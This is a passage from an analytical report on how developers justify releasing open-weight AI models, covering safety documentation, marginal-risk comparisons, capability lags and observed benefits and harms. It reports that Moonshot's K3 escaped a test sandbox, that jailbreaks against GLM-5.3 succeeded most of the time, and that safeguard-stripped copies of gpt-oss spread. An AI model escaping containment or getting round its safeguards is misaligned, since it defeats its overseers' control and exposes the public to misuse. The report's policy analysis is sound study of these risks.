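| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Liang's interviews, 2023–24; *Nature* paper, September 2025 | Cheap access, research | Misuse, discussed in September | GPT-4o, in September | Without filters, in September; retraining not found | Not found |
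| Llama 4, April 2025 | Framework, February 2025; model card, April 2025 | American leadership, from open AI in general | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Similar models, unnamed | Not found; other danger results not published | Framework thresholds and leadership team; rating not published |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Launch post, model card and test paper, August 2025 | Local use, privacy, research | Biology, hacking | o3 and named open models | Published | "High" threshold, applied by company leaders; biology cut-offs not published |
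| Grok 2.5, August 2025 | Model card, as the European Open Source AI Index recorded it in March 2026 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Gemma 4, April 2026 | Launch post, April 2026; report, July 2026 | Offline use, privacy | Harmful content | Earlier Gemma models | Not found | Framework cited; result not found |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Framework, April 2026; announcement, October 2026 | Home use, safety research | Hacking, weapons, loss of control | Not found | Framework requires them; results not found | Framework thresholds; two named officers |
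| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Launch posts, October 2026 | Uninterrupted access, cyber defence | Hacking | Kimi and DeepSeek models | Partners offered a less moderated version; results not found | Not found |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Technical post, October 2026 | Software inspection | Hacking | K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, closed models | Version with hacking data left in; retraining not found | No extension of the frontier; decider not found |
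| Ergo, December 2026 | Amazon's launch post, 1 December; Cornelißen on the licence, 2 December | Control, adaptation | Uses the licence bans | Rival models, for ability only | Not found | Company framework; result for Ergo not found |

For nine of the ten releases, the developer named a benefit, which takes little effort and helps to sell the model. Only OpenAI published tests of a copy of its model that it had retrained to be dangerous. The thinnest justifications come from different countries and years, and Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro more fully than several much richer American companies justified their releases.

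### What the surveys found

Casper and colleagues made the most direct count of safety documentation for open-weight models. They chose the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations that, as of 15 October 2025, had the most downloads on Hugging Face and had released a general-purpose model that year. They added six families of image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. They checked the developers' reports and model cards for five kinds of protection suited to open weights, and recorded whether each got no mention, a few sentences, a paragraph, or a section or paper of its own.

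| Safeguard mentioned | 10 language models | 6 image and video models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training that resists tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of tampered models | 1 | 0 |
| Release in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies | 0 | 0 |

That makes 9 mentions out of a possible 80. Only OpenAI mentions tampering tests, for gpt-oss. The training data count is generous because it includes some paragraphs about safety training later in development, which an attacker can undo more easily.

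Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this method has limits. Longer passages score higher regardless of quality, and developers may have done work they didn't report. The count also leaves out safeguards that work equally well for closed models, such as filters and ordinary refusal training, so Google gets no credit for testing Gemma 3 on weapons questions. A model with an empty row may still have had some safety testing.

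The results for image models are the most worrying because the developers in this survey wrote least about safety where the evidence of harm was strongest. NTIA found its clearest marginal risk in sexual images, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. Yet the documents for Stable Diffusion 1.x, the family NTIA singled out, mention none of the five safeguards.

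Paskov and colleagues found a similar result in a larger sample: one of 37 model families met all four practices they recommend. Transparency indices measure disclosure instead. The European Open Source AI Index checks whether a developer has published items such as weights, code, papers and a recognised open licence. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* scores the company's Nova models on a list of indicators. It gave Amazon the point for data acquisition because the company named its methods, including licensing, crawling the web and generating data with other models. Both help readers study how a company builds its models, but a developer could do well on many of these measures without testing whether its model helps anyone make a weapon.

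### Why are the documents so thin?

Casper and colleagues suggest that the gaps they found may exist because developers are not using these safeguards, are using them without writing it down, or are waiting for methods that work. The last explanation is persuasive for tamper-resistant training, which no laboratory has made reliable, but much less so for tampering tests, because OpenAI showed in August 2025 that a developer could run them.

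Some models probably don't need much documentation. Llada-8B, one of the ten in the survey, has only 8 billion parameters and came from an academic group. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities are near or at the frontier, to avoid burdening everyone else.

Competition is another likely cause. Open-weight models' share of traffic on a service run by Databricks rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, so a company that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Thorough tests also cost money and need specialists. Cost may explain a short report from a university, but it doesn't explain one from Amazon, which had already paid for similar assessments of its closed models.

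Laws have only recently begun to require more justification. No American law required a report on Grok 2.5 when xAI released it, and the EU's strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. xAI's framework cites California's statute by name, which suggests that legal duties have some effect. Without a duty to publish, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is hiding its results or never wrote up harmless ones.

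Some companies also seem to regard openness as good in itself. Musk presented the Grok weights as xAI's gift to the public, and Amazon presented Ergo's as a response to customer requests. A company that sees a release this way may not think it needs justifying.

### When the report follows the weights

DeepSeek published detailed safety results for R1 eight months after releasing the weights, and Google published its Gemma 4 report three months after releasing that model. Firms still building services on R1 could follow DeepSeek's advice to install their own filters, but the R1 paper came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

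Google's report made less difference because it had so few safety results. A late report is useful when it contains new evidence, which can also serve as a baseline for the developer's next model. Seven months after its release, Grok 2.5 still had no such report.

### Does a developer owe anyone a justification?

The case against requiring developers to justify a release starts from the freedom to publish. Nobody expects a programmer to prove that a new compiler will do more good than harm, although criminals use compilers too. Those who want to limit a freedom normally carry the burden of proof, and when NTIA looked for evidence to support restrictions in 2024, it found too little. The benefits of openness are also hard to predict because they come from strangers with their own ideas. A rule that developers must show these benefits before release would favour closed models, whose owners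 are rarely asked to justify the power they keep. It would also fall hardest on universities and small firms, since a large company could hire people to write the justification.

Much of this is right, but it is mainly an argument against needing permission. A developer can be free to publish a model and still owe an explanation to the people it may affect. Ergo's customers chose it and get the control that Amazon promises, but someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using a modified copy had no part in that choice. Only the developer can test the model before release, so if it stays silent, nobody else can supply the evidence in time.

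The comparison with closed models is the hardest part to answer. Keeping weights private also has downsides, and companies that do so should have to account for them. But wrongly withholding a model loses some months of benefit, while wrongly releasing one may be impossible to undo, which is a reason to ask more of companies that release weights. Tse and colleagues list many benefits of openness but conclude that these don't settle whether to release any specific frontier model.

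The worry about small developers is a reason to ask for less justification when a model is less capable. For a small academic model, a few sentences comparing it with stronger public ones would be enough, and Grok 2.5 needed little more. Ergo is different because Amazon calls it the best American open-weight model for coding, has the staff and the framework to test it, and has published such tests for models that it can still withdraw. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has set risk thresholds specific to open weights, so companies don't yet have an agreed standard to follow. Until they do, a developer of a model this capable can at least publish its own threshold and the result.

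## Is it a good argument that similar models are already available?

Google argued that Gemma added negligible risk because larger open models existed. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models, and Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. All three relied on the idea that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already download one that is just as useful. That is true of an exact copy, but when the models are only similar, the argument depends on which model the developer chose for comparison, whether attackers can use it, and how much of the new model's usefulness to attackers it already provides.

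### The six steps of a marginal-risk analysis

Kapoor and colleagues based their six-step procedure for estimating marginal risk on threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. One of their examples was the use of AI to make sexualised images of real people without their consent.

1. Identify the threat. Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know and of public figures.
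2. Describe the risk without open models. People had long done this with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add. Someone can fine-tune an open model to produce images of a particular person, and once they share that version, people with no skill can use it.
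5. Estimate how easily defenders could respond. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading, but websites can take down versions made for this purpose.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if the large platforms act, users may move to small or encrypted ones.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Four, including those on hacking and biological weapons, had no evidence for step 4, which measures what open models add. The studies weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they couldn't show that open models had made the world more dangerous, or that the models were safe.

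Developers' own comparisons tend to cover only step 4. A lower hacking score than a rival's doesn't show how well existing defences work or how quickly they could improve. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that even the full procedure covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of.

### Similar to what?

Kapoor and colleagues allow analysts to use several baselines, and the choice can decide the result. Developers have used at least five.

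- Meta compared Llama 3 with web search in its studies of hacking and weapons.
- Google compared Gemma with larger open models, and OpenAI used the best Chinese open models as one of its baselines for gpt-oss.
- Moonshot promised that K3.1 Pro wouldn't go beyond the best closed models, and Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 against closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
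- Google compared the content safety of Gemma 4 with that of its own earlier models.
- Meta now imagines a world without general-purpose AI when it decides which catastrophes to guard against.

A model's added risk usually looks largest when the baseline is a world without AI and smallest when it is the best closed model. A control group using web search used to be close to the first baseline, but search engines now show AI-written answers, so a group given "the internet" has more help than it did in 2024. A developer's own last model is a weak baseline for risk because the comparison shows only the developer's progress. Rivals may have passed that level long ago, or the last model may already have been too dangerous to publish.

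Comparing an open model with the best closed model makes the open one look least risky, but the people who might misuse it often can't use the closed one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Within five months, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple ways of getting round its safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if people distrust open models. But the nonprofit SaferAI had found something similar in the previous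 version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An ordinary criminal couldn't use Mythos Preview, so its existence doesn't show that GLM-5.3 added little to what criminals could do.

Closed models aren't automatically safer, as Kapoor and colleagues warn. A developer that uses a closed model as its baseline should test how well that model's safeguards work against someone who wants a dangerous answer.

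Price also affects who can use a model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AISI, compares costs at developers' advertised prices. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Comparing only scores would suggest that V4-Pro added nothing on those tasks, but an attacker could run it about 45 times for the price of one Opus run.

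### How small steps add up

Even if every developer honestly compares its release with the best open model of the day, the total risk can grow. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, warn that small increases can compound into a large one even though each release looks acceptable. OpenAI's researchers had the same worry about gpt-oss.

Suppose an index of the harm criminals could do with the best open model stands at 100, and every developer publishes a new model if it would raise the index by no more than 10%. Eight developers then publish one model each, and each model scores 5% higher than the last.

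| Release | Index of possible harm | Increase over the last open model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| Fourth | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| Fifth | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| Eighth | 148 | 5% | 48% |

All eight pass easily. If one developer had gone from 100 to 148 in a single release, the same rule would have stopped it.

One reply is that defences improve too. If defenders reduced the harm any given model could do by 3% between releases, the index would end at about 116 instead of 148. Keeping it at 100 would take a reduction of about 4.8% each time. Tse and colleagues account for this in their framework, where the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how well society can withstand misuse at the time of release. They add that openness can help defenders by giving them models they can adapt and run themselves.

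But defenders don't improve automatically, and some of their habits help attackers. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before sending users the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but hadn't yet shipped. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Mozilla could shorten the delay, but until software makers do that, better models will make it more dangerous.

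Another reply is that one firm's restraint may change nothing. If the seventh developer in the example holds back and a rival publishes an equivalent model a month later, the restraint prevents a month of slightly higher risk and delays the benefits by a month. This can be a good reason for that developer to publish, but all eight developers can give the same reason. That explains why the index keeps rising, but it doesn't make the total any less harmful. In 2024, NTIA warned against justifying an unsafe release by pointing to equally unsafe models.

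Developers could instead measure every release from a fixed reference point. If the limit were 25% above the starting level, the fifth release would exceed it, although it adds no more than the first did. That seems unfair to the fifth developer. If a company that ignores the limit has already published a model at 128, stopping others from matching it also gives up benefits while preventing very little harm. As a compromise, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the trend across releases should change the threshold. It would help if developers published both the increase over the last open model, which shows the effect of one company's decision, and the increase since a fixed date, which shows whether everyone's decisions together are becoming dangerous.

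### How far behind are open models?

Developers often say that their models trail the best closed ones, and several groups have measured the gap. These groups usually find the first closed model that reached the open model's score and count the time between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed.

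Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking, based on about fifteen tests, most of which measure whether a model can build a working attack. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how it scores a model from its results on a chosen set of tests, adjusting for each test's difficulty. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the index to compare GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience, and also tested them on simulated networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. Mozilla supports open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

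| Measured by | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, mostly building attacks | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
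| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Open models, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon's Ergo, on release in December 2026 | 175 days |

The gap between open-weight and closed models isn't closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. By Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. However, AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed since 2025.

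These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for well-known tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, a post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones that developers can't train for and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often run open models on other companies' servers, where faults can lower the scores. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. The gap also depends on the index used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which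 scored 58.

### What a lag says about a release

A model that is six months behind the best closed models doesn't extend what AI can do, but it may still add a lot to what an attacker can download. Whenever an open-weight model narrows the gap with closed models, it does so by beating every earlier open-weight model. Its developer therefore can't argue that people could already download something as good, only that the improvement was small. K3.1 Pro beat every earlier open-weight model in general ability, though it scored slightly below V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's own hacking test.

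The argument is much stronger for a model that is weaker than the best open model already available. Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index, and K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had been public for four weeks when Ergo came out. Amazon could have argued that attackers had no general reason to prefer Ergo, and then checked whether that was also true for hacking and biology.

Months are also a poor measure of how much a release adds, because progress is uneven. The average gap of four months equalled 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. An open model that matches the closed models from just before those jumps adds much less than one that matches the closed models from just after them, even if the two sets of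 closed models appeared only weeks apart.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A shorter lag makes it easier for a developer to argue that its model adds nothing new, but it also gives defenders less time to repair their systems. Moonshot's assurance that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months is useful because it indicates roughly how much time defenders had, but it doesn't show that three months was enough.

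In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one. If Chinese developers had kept their strongest models closed, attackers would probably have waited months for an equivalent. If only one company had done so, the delay would have been shorter, and perhaps very short if another Chinese model was close behind, as V4.1-Flash was in hacking. The argument that similar models are already available is therefore fair for a company in the middle of the field, but doubtful for the company with the best model.

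### Does the benefit shrink as well?

If a nearly identical model is already public, a new release adds little risk but also little benefit, because people could use the existing model for the same work. The availability of similar models can therefore justify a release only if they can replace the new model more fully in harmful uses than in beneficial ones.

For example, suppose a model would do 40 units of good and 100 units of harm if nothing like it existed. The table shows what its release adds in four situations.

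| What people can already use | Share of the good it supplies | Share of the harm it allows | Added good | Added harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing similar | 0% | 0% | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| A nearly identical open model | 90% | 90% | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| An open model that many honest users avoid | 50% | 90% | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| A closed model with working safeguards | 90% | 20% | 4 | 80 | −76 |

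In the second row, the developer can truthfully say that the existing model has cut the added risk by nine-tenths, but the release still does more harm than good. In the third, the release becomes worthwhile because criminals will use any model that works, while some honest users can't use the existing one. A bank may refuse a model from a foreign supplier, and a public body may need a licence that doesn't come with the existing model. In the last row, the closed model already meets most honest users' needs but blocks most misuse, so the release looks worse than it would if nothing similar existed.

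Real developers would struggle to estimate these percentages. Casper and colleagues point out that it is hard to track how open-weight models spread and how people use them, which makes it hard to weigh their harms and benefits. But a developer can at least say who would use its model instead of the existing one, and why.

None of the main developers has taken existing models into account when assessing both the risks and the benefits of a release. Google and OpenAI did so when they estimated the risks of Gemma and gpt-oss, but not when they described the benefits. Moonshot said that publishing K3.1 Pro would let more organisations inspect their own software, but many of them could have used V4.1-Flash, which was already public and had done slightly better on Moonshot's test of writing attacks. Amazon claimed an added benefit, saying that customers wanted an open model from a partner they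 trusted and that no American one was competitive, but it didn't give a similar account of the added risk. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI does tell developers to weigh added risk against added benefit.

Mistral had most of what it needed to make this argument for Large 4. It reported that two Chinese open-weight models scored higher on an independent hacking test, which suggests that attackers gained little from the release. It also argued that companies might not be able to trust Chinese models, which would mean that some honest users gained a lot. Mistral used the first point to describe its model's abilities and the second to sell it. Together, the two points make a reasonable case for publishing the weights, if enough customers refuse the Chinese models and can afford to run a trillion-parameter model.

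## Did the promised benefits and the feared harms appear after release?

Mistral's case for Large 4 depends on a prediction that many customers who refuse Chinese models will use it. The model is too new to test this, but Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss have been public for more than a year. Developers expected open weights to bring cheaper AI, more competition, outside research, privacy and better security, while critics expected crime and abuse. Some of each has happened, but it is often unclear how much depended on the weights being open. DeepSeek, for example, could have sold R1 just as cheaply through its own API without releasing them.

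### Lower prices and wider access

The best price data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one account. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores but handled under 30% of the tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that if everyone using a closed model that was both worse and more expensive than an open one had switched, they would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025, some 70% of what the market spent. They also estimated the benefit people actually received from open models, at $350 million to $1.23 billion, by imagining that everyone who used them had moved to closed ones.

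Both figures are rough. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and the analysis leaves out chatbot subscriptions, fine-tuned models and models people run on their own machines. The smaller figure is also based on the assumption that without open weights people would have paid closed-model prices. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and charged the same, its customers would have saved nearly as much. But Nagle and Yue don't count what people built by adapting open models, which they think could be worth more than the direct savings. Nagle also holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Demirer's three co-authors work for Amazon or Microsoft, which sell access to both open and closed models.

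People used open-weight models much more in 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* estimates that the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January to 23% in July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports figures from Vercel, a cloud company that routes customers' requests to different models. Mozilla gave an estimate for AI use in general.

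| Source | Period | Open-weight share of tokens or use | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | About 20% | Under 5% |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2025 | Under 30% | Not given |
| Mozilla | Published July 2026 | About a third | 4% |
| *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* | One week in July 2026 | At most 77% | Not given |
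| Vaughan-Nichols | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |

The 77% is an upper limit because it includes closed models from smaller companies. The other figures cover different customers, so they don't form a single trend. According to Vercel, a token from an open-weight model cost about an eighth as much as one from a closed model. Closed models didn't lose business in absolute terms. The four American companies' traffic on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, but total traffic grew more than a hundredfold.

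Some large companies have moved part of their AI work to open models. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, the telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and plans to reach 70% within a year. The dating app Tinder began sending some users' requests to open-weight models after its projected annual AI bill rose from $1 million to $10 million in six months. But Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business.

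Evidence that open weights made closed models cheaper is weaker. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) claims that each major open-source release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors. Its statistical test found a break in the price trend in May 2024. DeepSeek-V2 came out around then, but so did OpenAI's cheaper GPT-4o, and the test can't separate their effects. The paper's most dramatic example, a 600-fold fall in price since GPT-3, ends with a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. AI would therefore have become much cheaper without open weights, though perhaps more slowly.

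Open weights do have one direct effect on price, because they let rival companies sell the same model. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for customers on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 offering some of the same models. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its list price for its models' output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. Because the weights were public, customers could look for another host instead of having to pay the higher price or switch models. None of these studies measures how much customers save this way.

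### Competition

The number of organisations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Most of the newcomers specialised in open models, while the number of closed developers barely changed. This is good evidence that openness was associated with new competitors, and many of the newcomers probably started by adapting somebody else's weights. It is less clear that they threatened the leading developers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models gave the best value at low and middle prices, but that closed models made the fewest mistakes on hard science questions. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that open models were mostly used for large volumes of lower-value work.

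Investors seem to have expected a similar result from Kimi K3. In the three days around its launch, shares in Zhipu (Z.ai), which develops the open-weight GLM models, fell 35%, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17%. Contracts that track the expected value of Anthropic fell 1.8%, and those for OpenAI fell 5%. These contracts are thinly traded, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* warns that other news was moving markets that week. Still, the figures suggest that a strong open-weight model may hurt other open-weight developers more than it hurts the companies it was supposed to challenge.

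Meta and OpenAI had also predicted that open releases would strengthen American leadership. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them, according to Mozilla. OpenRouter's customers care a lot about price, so Chinese models probably do better there than elsewhere. Still, events have matched Meta's warning that other countries would supply open models if America didn't more closely than its hope that American ones would become the standard.

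### Outside research and security

Casper and colleagues credit R1's release with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some of this research requires the weights because it involves examining a model's internal calculations or retraining it. Casper and colleagues give examples but don't count the results or say what developers did with them.

Other outside research needs much less access. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, which sells security products, and found weaknesses in all of them, especially when an attacker kept trying over several messages. Cisco could have done much of this work through a hosted model's API, if the provider's terms allowed it. Downloading the weights gives researchers more freedom, since the developer can't close their accounts or change the model halfway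 through a study.

For scrutiny to make open models safer, as Zuckerberg argued it does, developers also have to fix the weaknesses it uncovers, and they can do that only in their next model. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones. To support Zuckerberg's claim, researchers would have to show that developers of open-weight models fix problems faster, or end up with fewer, than developers of closed ones. The best evidence of a security benefit so far is a single case, Hugging Face's use of a Z.ai model to respond to the July 2026 break-in.

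### Privacy and local control

Of the promised benefits, privacy depends most clearly on having the weights, and it is also the hardest to measure. OpenRouter's and Vercel's figures don't include a hospital's use of a model on its own computers. The use those companies record passes through other people's servers, so it isn't evidence of privacy.

Kulp reports that open-weight models are more popular in heavily regulated industries, as one would expect if local control mattered to them. But 26% of the 1,411 developers in a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData named security, privacy or compliance as a problem with open models. Only the cost of computing came up more often, at 27%. The survey also found that open models reached production, meaning everyday use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so its findings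 against open models are more convincing than those in their favour. Mozilla also notes that closed providers usually include security certificates and promises not to keep customers' data, which some buyers may find easier than protecting a server themselves.

Mozilla's examples of local control are small-scale. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and farmers in East Africa can diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. A remote API couldn't provide these benefits, but they came from specialised models, so they are weak evidence of what Llama or gpt-oss achieved.

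### What download counts measure

Developers often cite downloads as proof that people benefit, but a download count only measures how often people or their software requested the files. A company may download the same model every time it starts a new server, while a hospital may download it once and use it for thousands of patients. The count also leaves out copies that people share privately or through BitTorrent.

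*Beyond the Binary* uses Hugging Face's download rankings as a sign of how fast models spread. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on the site were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. The paper says that studies of the economic effect of such models are limited, and infers the models' possible value from research on open-source software and open science.

Download rankings can show which models attract interest, and many downloads make it more likely that copies will survive if the developer later withdraws the model. But download counts don't separate fraudsters from clinics, so they can't show whether a release did more good than harm.

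### Models without safeguards

The prediction that people would remove the safeguards from open-weight models came true almost immediately. Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have found open-weight models trained further specifically for malicious tasks, and that Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break its rules.

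The number of altered versions doesn't measure harm, for the same reason that downloads don't measure benefit. Some versions may be near-copies of each other that hardly anyone uses. Users of the rest may include researchers, novelists and others tired of refusals, as well as criminals. One popular version could do more damage than a hundred obscure ones. A better measure would be how often people use these versions and for what, but nobody can observe that on private computers.

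The altered versions don't undermine OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss, because OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and tested a copy without them. They are a bigger problem for Mistral, whose main safety figure for Large 4 was how often the released version refused malicious hacking requests.

### Abusive images

The best-documented harm is the use of modified open-weight image models to make child abuse material. Much of the evidence comes from investigators such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images online. This harm matches warnings that Hugging Face and NTIA both gave in 2024.

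The effect of releasing the weights is also easier to isolate for this harm than for others. People train these models further to produce abusive images and share the modified versions, which a closed provider could detect and stop. The images circulate, and often the modified models do too, so investigators can collect them. Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on how common and severe such abuse is remain limited, so its full scale is unknown. But the evidence is much stronger than for any other harm, and the justifications for Llama, gpt-oss and Kimi hardly discuss this kind of model.

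### Why attacks are hard to trace

Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' security analyses. Companies can search only the records they have, which makes misuse of closed models far more visible than misuse of open ones.

Developers can track misuse of a hosted model more easily than misuse of downloaded weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from Claude, about 3.4 million of them for Moonshot. The claims remain contested, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. Anthropic could count the accounts and requests, but Moonshot has no such records when a criminal runs a downloaded copy of Kimi.

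Investigators can still connect an incident to an open-weight model if they seize a computer with the weights on it, or find that an attacker's software sent requests to a named model. If another company hosted the model, it may have kept records. Sometimes the people responsible describe what they did. Usually, though, a victim has only an email or a damaged computer, and neither shows whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

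Technical methods of tracing models don't yet fill this gap. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks that developers can add to a model's output as it writes, but anyone who runs the model can turn these off. Watermarks inside the weights are harder to remove, and other methods can be used to identify which model a modified version came from. Both mostly help someone who has the suspect model, which the victim of a phishing email does not have.

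A list of known incidents would therefore undercount those involving open-weight models, so a short list would be weak evidence that such incidents are rare. AISI's hacking tests and the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 don't settle the question either, because they concern what criminals could do rather than what they have done.

Hays (2024), in *The debate over open versus closed AI models is ‘ridiculous’*, recalls reports from earlier that year that Chinese military researchers had used Llama to create a model for military use, a rare case in which outsiders could identify the underlying model. Meta's use policy prohibited this, which confirms that a licence can't stop users the company can't reach. When asked about the safety issue at a conference that December, Meta vice-president Manohar Paluri talked about the benefits of open source instead.

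The case is less clear as evidence of harm. Building a model doesn't mean it was used in the field, and the researchers might have done nearly as well with Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights were already public. The reports support NTIA's warning that rival governments could build on American models, but they don't show how much doing so helps those governments' armed forces.

### Have developers reviewed their decisions?

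A developer could learn a lot by checking its predictions a year later and publishing what it got right. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is probably still the best example, because OpenAI looked for misuse of each version before it released the next. A developer that releases everything at once loses this chance to reconsider, although it can still use what it learns when deciding about its next model.

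More recently, developers have published new information after release without reconsidering whether they should have released the weights. DeepSeek's late safety results for R1 didn't address that question. Moonshot published a hacking score for K3 about three months after releasing the weights, but only as a baseline for K3.1 Pro. K3's escape from a test sandbox had given Moonshot good reason to reassess K3 itself. Zuckerberg promised to change Meta's strategy if harmful examples emerged, but didn't say who would look for them or how many it would take.

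The same companies publish more about misuse of their closed models. OpenAI has described how it caught hackers using its API, and Meta's report on the hosted Muse Spark covers the company's monitoring of suspicious users. Neither company can monitor private copies of gpt-oss or Muse Spark Open this way.

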